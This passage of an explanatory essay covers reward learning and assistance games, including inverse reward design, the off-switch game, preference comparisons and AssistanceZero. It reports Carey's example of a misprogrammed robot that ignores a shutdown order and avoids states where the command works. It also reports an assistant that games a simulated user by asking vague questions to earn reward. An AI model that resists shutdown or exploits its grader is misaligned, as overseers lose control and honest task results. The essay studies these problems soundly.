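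In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she never considers lava. Suppose that in training the robot can walk around a lawn, over 10 cells of dirt, or across it, over 6 cells of grass. Each dirt cell has a reward of −1. The engineer chooses between two proxies, one for each route, and picks the one that sends the robot around. If the true reward for a grass cell is −3, the routes are worth −10 and −18, and with β = 0.5 she would pick this proxy 98% of the time. If it is −1, the same as dirt, the routes are worth −10 and −6, and she would pick it only 12% of the time. If both values seemed equally likely beforehand, her choice raises the probability of −3 to 89%.

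Her choice gives no information about lava. If the robot starts with equal probabilities that a lava cell is worth −20, 0 or +20, those probabilities don't change, because all three values lead to the same behavior in a place without lava.

The robot may still cross lava even when it is uncertain about the reward. Suppose the straight route now has 4 dirt cells and 2 lava cells, and a detour has 10 dirt cells. Lava is worth 0 on average, so the straight route has an expected value of −4 and beats the detour at −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each route by its worst plausible reward. The straight route then scores −44, and the robot takes the detour. It would also take the detour if the unfamiliar cells were full of gold. They acknowledge this drawback and would like the robot to ask the designer in such cases.

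In simulated grid worlds, robots that reasoned this way avoided lava much more often than robots that took the proxy literally. They did so even when they had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the literal robots. Inference became harder for the others because it relied on behavior planned from the classifier's labels rather than from the raw readings. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, so the tests don't show whether real designers err in the way the formula assumes.

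The method uses the outside knowledge that the no-free-lunch theorem requires, but someone has to supply that knowledge. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the agent must already know: the proxy, the set of proxies the designer could have chosen, and how an agent would behave under each. The candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their model of the designer's errors is simple and leaves out systematic bias.

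### Many rewards for one behavior

The full calculation is slow, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by treating the behavior that the proxy produces in training as a set of demonstrations. This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior. In *Reward*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) ask their students to identify the method's basic limitation, which is that a reward of 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal and so explains any behavior.

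Even with that case ruled out, many rewards still fit the manager's choice. In the first cooling example, any price between $0.24 and about $0.53 per degree-hour is consistent with a manager choosing option B. If the price of electricity doubles, a manager who values a degree-hour at $0.30 will switch to the cheaper option C, while one who values it at $0.50 will stay with B. An agent that has only seen the manager choose B can't tell which option to choose at the new electricity price.

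Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Demonstrations can't reveal whether a reward includes bonuses of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell described, but those bonuses don't change which policy is best. The weight the reward gives to comfort matters, however, because it affects what the agent should do in new conditions.

Abel and Herrmann mention two remedies. An algorithm can favor certain rewards, such as simple ones, or the observer can intervene and see how the behavior changes. The first selects an answer without new evidence for it. The second is like watching the manager after the price doubles, which shows whether a degree-hour is worth more or less than $0.48. Even this range assumes that the manager picked the best option, because picking B out of habit would give no evidence of what a degree-hour is worth.

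### A goal that only the person knows

People who want a robot to learn from them have a reason not to act as they would alone. Someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot never shows it where the spare coffee is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe learning from people as a game with two players, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The person and the robot both receive the reward

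R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates it by watching what the person does. Its aim stays fixed throughout: to get the person what they want. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

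In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person working alone would do best to make two paperclips, worth 1.02. From this, the robot would learn only that θ is above 0.5, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, a robot that assumes people make the best pair for themselves infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's items. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without any extra reward for either.

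### What the agent gains by asking

By the same reasoning, a robot can have grounds to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action whose value to a person, U, is uncertain to the robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. A rational person who knows U stops the robot exactly when U is negative.

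Suppose a heating controller can shut down the boiler for the night. Shutting it down is worth 10 if the family is away and −10 if they are at home.

| Probability that the family is away | Act at once | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the table, the gain from asking falls from 4 to 0.1 as the controller becomes more certain, and a fallible person makes asking worse than acting once the controller is 90% sure. Acting without asking is sometimes right, as in their example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to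 preschool. But a robot that wrongly considers itself well informed, or the person foolish, will deny an adult the off switch too.

### When the agent's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer to a person. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ, then ignores an order to shut down. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the loss is then 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, while no outcome is worth more than 2, so the robot does more harm than good on average.

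The theorem about deferring assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct given what it has seen, so it doesn't cover this robot. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game accepts shutdown under four conditions, including that the person never asks for a shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the person has observed. Carey prefers a shutdown command that works even if everything the robot has inferred is wrong. In his example, such a command raises the average return to 0.9. However, the faulty robot has a reason to avoid the states in which the command works, if it can.

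*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) partly answers the worry about mistaken models of people. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A robot that assumes people simply do what the task requires can't learn much from a block at the side, because it fits both shapes. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is b, the block raises it to at most 2b/(1 + b). For b = 0.25, that is 0.4, so the robot still builds the second shape. Placing a block on top also suggests the second shape, so the person has no next move that can get them the first.

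A robot that treats actions as signals avoids this problem. It infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Other researchers had objected that this approach fails if the person isn't trying to signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot is more responsive to the person either way, which gives the person more control over the result.

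Their answer is convincing where people can learn from the outcome. Someone who wants the second shape and carelessly starts at the side will get the wrong shape but can start on top next time. With the other robot, someone who wants the first shape can't correct the result this way. The answer doesn't help with Carey's example, in which the faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ, so no signal about θ can change its choice.

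Honest signals are also harder to get when a system learns from several people. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) warn that people whose interests differ may act strategically. A car that minimizes the sum of squared deviations from its passengers' preferred temperatures chooses 23 °C if they want 21 and 25 °C. The passenger who wants 21 °C can get it by pretending to want 17 °C. Fickinger and colleagues study whether people would mislead the robot less if they first had to live with the choices they demonstrate. A passenger who had to ride alone at 17 °C to support the claim might prefer to be honest.

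### What comparisons leave open

Developers of language models often train their reward models on comparisons, in which people say which of two answers is better. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A's reward is 1 higher than answer B's, raters choose A about 73% of the time. If raters are evenly split, the model gives both answers the same reward.

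Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split has another explanation. One answer may be much better in a way that raters would notice only if they looked carefully, such as a subtle error in the other. He replaces the difference in reward with

η + β(R_A − R_B)

Here R is the reward that raters would assign after full consideration, β measures how much attention they pay to this pair, and η is any habitual preference, such as for longer answers. Raters choose A 55% of the time both when the true reward difference is 0.2 with β = 1 and when it is 4 with β = 0.05. In both cases, the standard model estimates that the two answers have nearly equal rewards.

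This can reverse a ranking even if the majority of raters prefers the better answer in every pair. Suppose three answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, because the merits of A take longer to see. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, so an agent trained on them would prefer B to A. More votes would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

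A better algorithm can't solve the problem from the votes alone. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of habitual preferences fits the data perfectly. If raters have no such habits, we can infer from the votes which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. An agent needs the size of the difference to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

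Xing also looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Among 32 models and 15,001 votes, 4.2% of the variation in a weighted measure of the results was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and exceed 3.5% one time in twenty. The effect is small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that different people voting on different questions could also produce cycles without any lack of attention. The votes are stronger evidence against a single score for each model than for his explanation.

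One remedy is to record how long each person takes to vote as well as the vote itself. In an older experiment that Xing reanalyzed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore carried information about the size of the difference, while single votes carried almost none. Nobody has yet shown that recording response times works as well when raters compare long answers.

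### Moved or removed

A skeptic can say that these methods only replace the assumption that the reward is correct with the assumption that a formula for how people choose, rate and make mistakes is correct. If the formula is wrong, more data can make the agent more confident in the wrong reward, leaving it little reason to ask for human input.

A defender can answer that the new assumption is easier to test, because researchers can compare predictions of what people will do with what they do. No one can directly compare a reward function with a goal that exists only in someone's mind. An agent that stays uncertain about the goal can also correct its idea of it after training, while an agent with a fixed reward has no reason to try.

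The largest test so far supports part of each answer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which house they wanted. There were over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant predicts the goal and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to plan.

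The researchers first tested eight models of how people build. The two based on the usual assumption that people try to maximize their reward predicted poorly and finished houses much faster than real players. The most useful models combined planning with imitation of recorded players. The tests let the researchers detect that the usual assumption was wrong here and choose a better model.

In a study with real players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed. Players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them. But the players were building houses they had been given, so they never had to work out what they wanted. The assistant learned to act without knowing the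 goal, but its training reward was correct by construction, because the program knew the correct house and scored every block against it.

The same assumption appears in theoretical work. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. But their methods assume that the assistant sees the pair's true reward after each round, whereas a real assistant often sees only a polite "thanks".

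Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the user's hidden task was completed. Researchers have since used simulated users to train assistants to ask clarifying questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), for example, a fixed simulator answers the assistant's questions, and the training program scores the final answer against a known correct one. The simulator serves as the model of the person, and an assistant can exploit its faults. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that a cooperative simulated user responded to vague questions by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The assistant soon learned to keep asking whether the user wanted to add anything else. This earned high rewards in training but failed on more complex tasks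 that required precise questions, so the researchers had to write a stricter simulated user for training.
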